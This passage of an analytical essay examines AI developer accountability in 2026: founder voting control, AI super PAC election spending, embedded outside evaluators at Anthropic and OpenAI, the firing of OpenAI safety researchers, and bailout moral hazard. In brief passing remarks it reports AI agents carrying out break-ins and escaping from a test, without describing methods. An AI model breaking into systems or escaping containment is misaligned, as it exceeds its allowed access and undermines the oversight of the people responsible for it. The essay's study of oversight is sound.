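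But founders who want to race get the same protection. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled most of Meta's votes since before it went public in 2012. That control left him free to give up some profit to protect teenagers, yet Meta still ended up in its settlement with the states. Ritter's figures measure only returns, so they don't show which reading is right. He found that technology companies with dual-class stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, but this may just mean that the most promising companies can get investors to accept a dual-class structure.

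Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't guarantee correction either. Experts interviewed by ABC News said the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders, not outsiders harmed by Claude, can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit with the public interest.

Control of the votes doesn't free Anthropic from people with money either. It has enough cash for now, but if growth stalled for long, it would need new money to meet its spending commitments, and whoever provided that money could set conditions. Its suppliers already have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing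 raises a costly question*, suggests a good test, which is whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors can also try to change the laws that would make them pay for harm. In American elections, most of their visible money goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

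The money came from two networks with opposing goals. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections, so the $79 million excludes that gift.

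Sledge analysed federal election records and found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Stan gives slightly higher figures for the two sides, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him.

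Bores lost, but the result is poor evidence that Leading the Future's money worked. His side spent almost twice as much as his opponents' side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district didn't elect an opponent of regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

The networks were more careful in the general election. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The largest amount, $4.8 million, came from committees linked to Leading the Future and supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future put most of its other general election money into safe seats, where its candidates would almost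 certainly have won without it. A high success rate there would not show that the money swayed voters, though the winners might be grateful for the support. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Voters often couldn't tell from AI super PACs' advertisements what the money was for. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Someone who voted for either candidate after watching was not expressing a view on AI law.

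### What the spending obtained

After the November 2026 election, Leading the Future was still asking for its main goal, a national law that would override state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025, a month before the network launched, to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. New York adopted the RAISE Act in December 2025, after its governor negotiated a narrower version. Companies had objected to the original bill, but most of the election spending came after the narrowing and so can't have caused it.

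The spending might also have effects that election results don't show. Sledge describes the strategy as a copy of one that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024, in which a super PAC builds up a very large fund, punishes a few opponents and supports friends in both parties. If it works, legislators who have never faced an attack drop their bills because they expect one, and spending records would not show those bills. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides have also been active in state elections. A much smaller sum may frighten a candidate for a state legislature.

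Political spending can make financial sense even if it usually fails. If a liability law would cost AI developers $100 billion, spending $50 million to stop it would pay off as long as it lowered the law's chance of passing by more than 0.05 percentage points. No study of a single election could detect an effect that small. The low cost of influence is therefore a reason to expect companies to try it, but not evidence that they succeed.

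Spending money to support regulation can also be self-interested. A common rule can restrain a race between developers, and a developer that already pays for safety tests gains when its rivals have to pay for them too. Such a rule can still be good for the public, but a company's support for it doesn't prove that it would cost the company anything.

Official records also have gaps. Bot Mutiny, citing Sledge's article, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

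### What outsiders can see

Regulators and courts can act only on harm they know about, and for most of the incidents in 2026 they depended on the developer to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their agents' break-ins by searching records that nobody else could read. Both companies have since given outside evaluators access, but on terms they helped set.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each evaluator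 works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some redaction is reasonable, since a full account of how an agent escaped from a test could help someone repeat the attack. But readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph would have revealed a security weakness or an embarrassing decision. An evaluator could help by stating whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Delay also matters, because developers replace their models quickly. If a report on a model appears three months late, many customers will already have moved to the next one.

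The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power. Examiners work for government agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can publish a critical report, but it relies on customers, investors or officials to act on it. It also needs developers to keep cooperating, a concern that had already influenced its report on the Hugging Face break-in. Even so, six people with an employee's access are much more likely to notice a hidden problem than a regulator that waits to be notified by email.

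### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also tell outsiders what is happening inside a developer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

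The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would have to know what the researchers shared, whether METR was entitled to it, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules. OpenAI did not cut METR off, and included it in its agreements the following month.

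Whoever is right, other employees who can't tell which conversations with METR are safe may stick to questions that a manager has approved. Evaluators would then learn less from staff, even though their formal access hadn't changed. OpenAI could limit this by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator without asking first.

### Too important to fail

A developer that expects a government to rescue it faces the same moral hazard as one with insurance. Suppose a developer is considering a huge order for computing power, with a 60% chance of making $60 billion and a 40% chance of losing $100 billion. On average it would lose $4 billion, so it declines. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the government would cover the loss, its expected loss from failure drops from $40 billion to $32 billion. The order is now worth $4 billion on average, so the developer goes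 ahead even though no one has promised a rescue.

Anthropic's first filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Many of the companies expecting payment also own part of Anthropic. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, has offered to lend it money to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. If Anthropic stopped paying, these companies would lose money in several ways. People who own no AI shares would also bear some of the risk of a downturn, as *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) points out. A government might step in to protect them.

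The American government has said that it wouldn't bail out AI developers. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure, but withdrew the remark after criticism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other developers would take the place of one that failed.

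Such statements are easy to make before a crisis. In September 2008 the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, then rescued the insurer AIG a day later. In August 2025 it bought about a tenth of the struggling chipmaker Intel, showing it will put public money into a technology company it considers strategically important. Neither case proves that it would save an AI developer, but an investor could reasonably put the chance above zero.

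The government apparently didn't consider Anthropic indispensable in 2026, when it excluded the company from Pentagon work and made it withdraw its two best models. But the Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests that replacing a developer takes time. It could risk the change partly because OpenAI was ready to take over. If only one developer could do the work, officials might hesitate to punish it even after a serious accident. That hesitation would protect the developer without a bailout and directly weaken legal penalties.

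A government rescue doesn't have to protect the people who took the risk. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, it kept the factories running, but the old shareholders lost almost everything. AI founders and investors who expected to be treated like those shareholders would still have good reason to avoid ruin. But suppliers and lenders who expected the government to pay them would have less reason to worry about a developer failing, and they might keep offering a reckless developer the same terms as a careful one.
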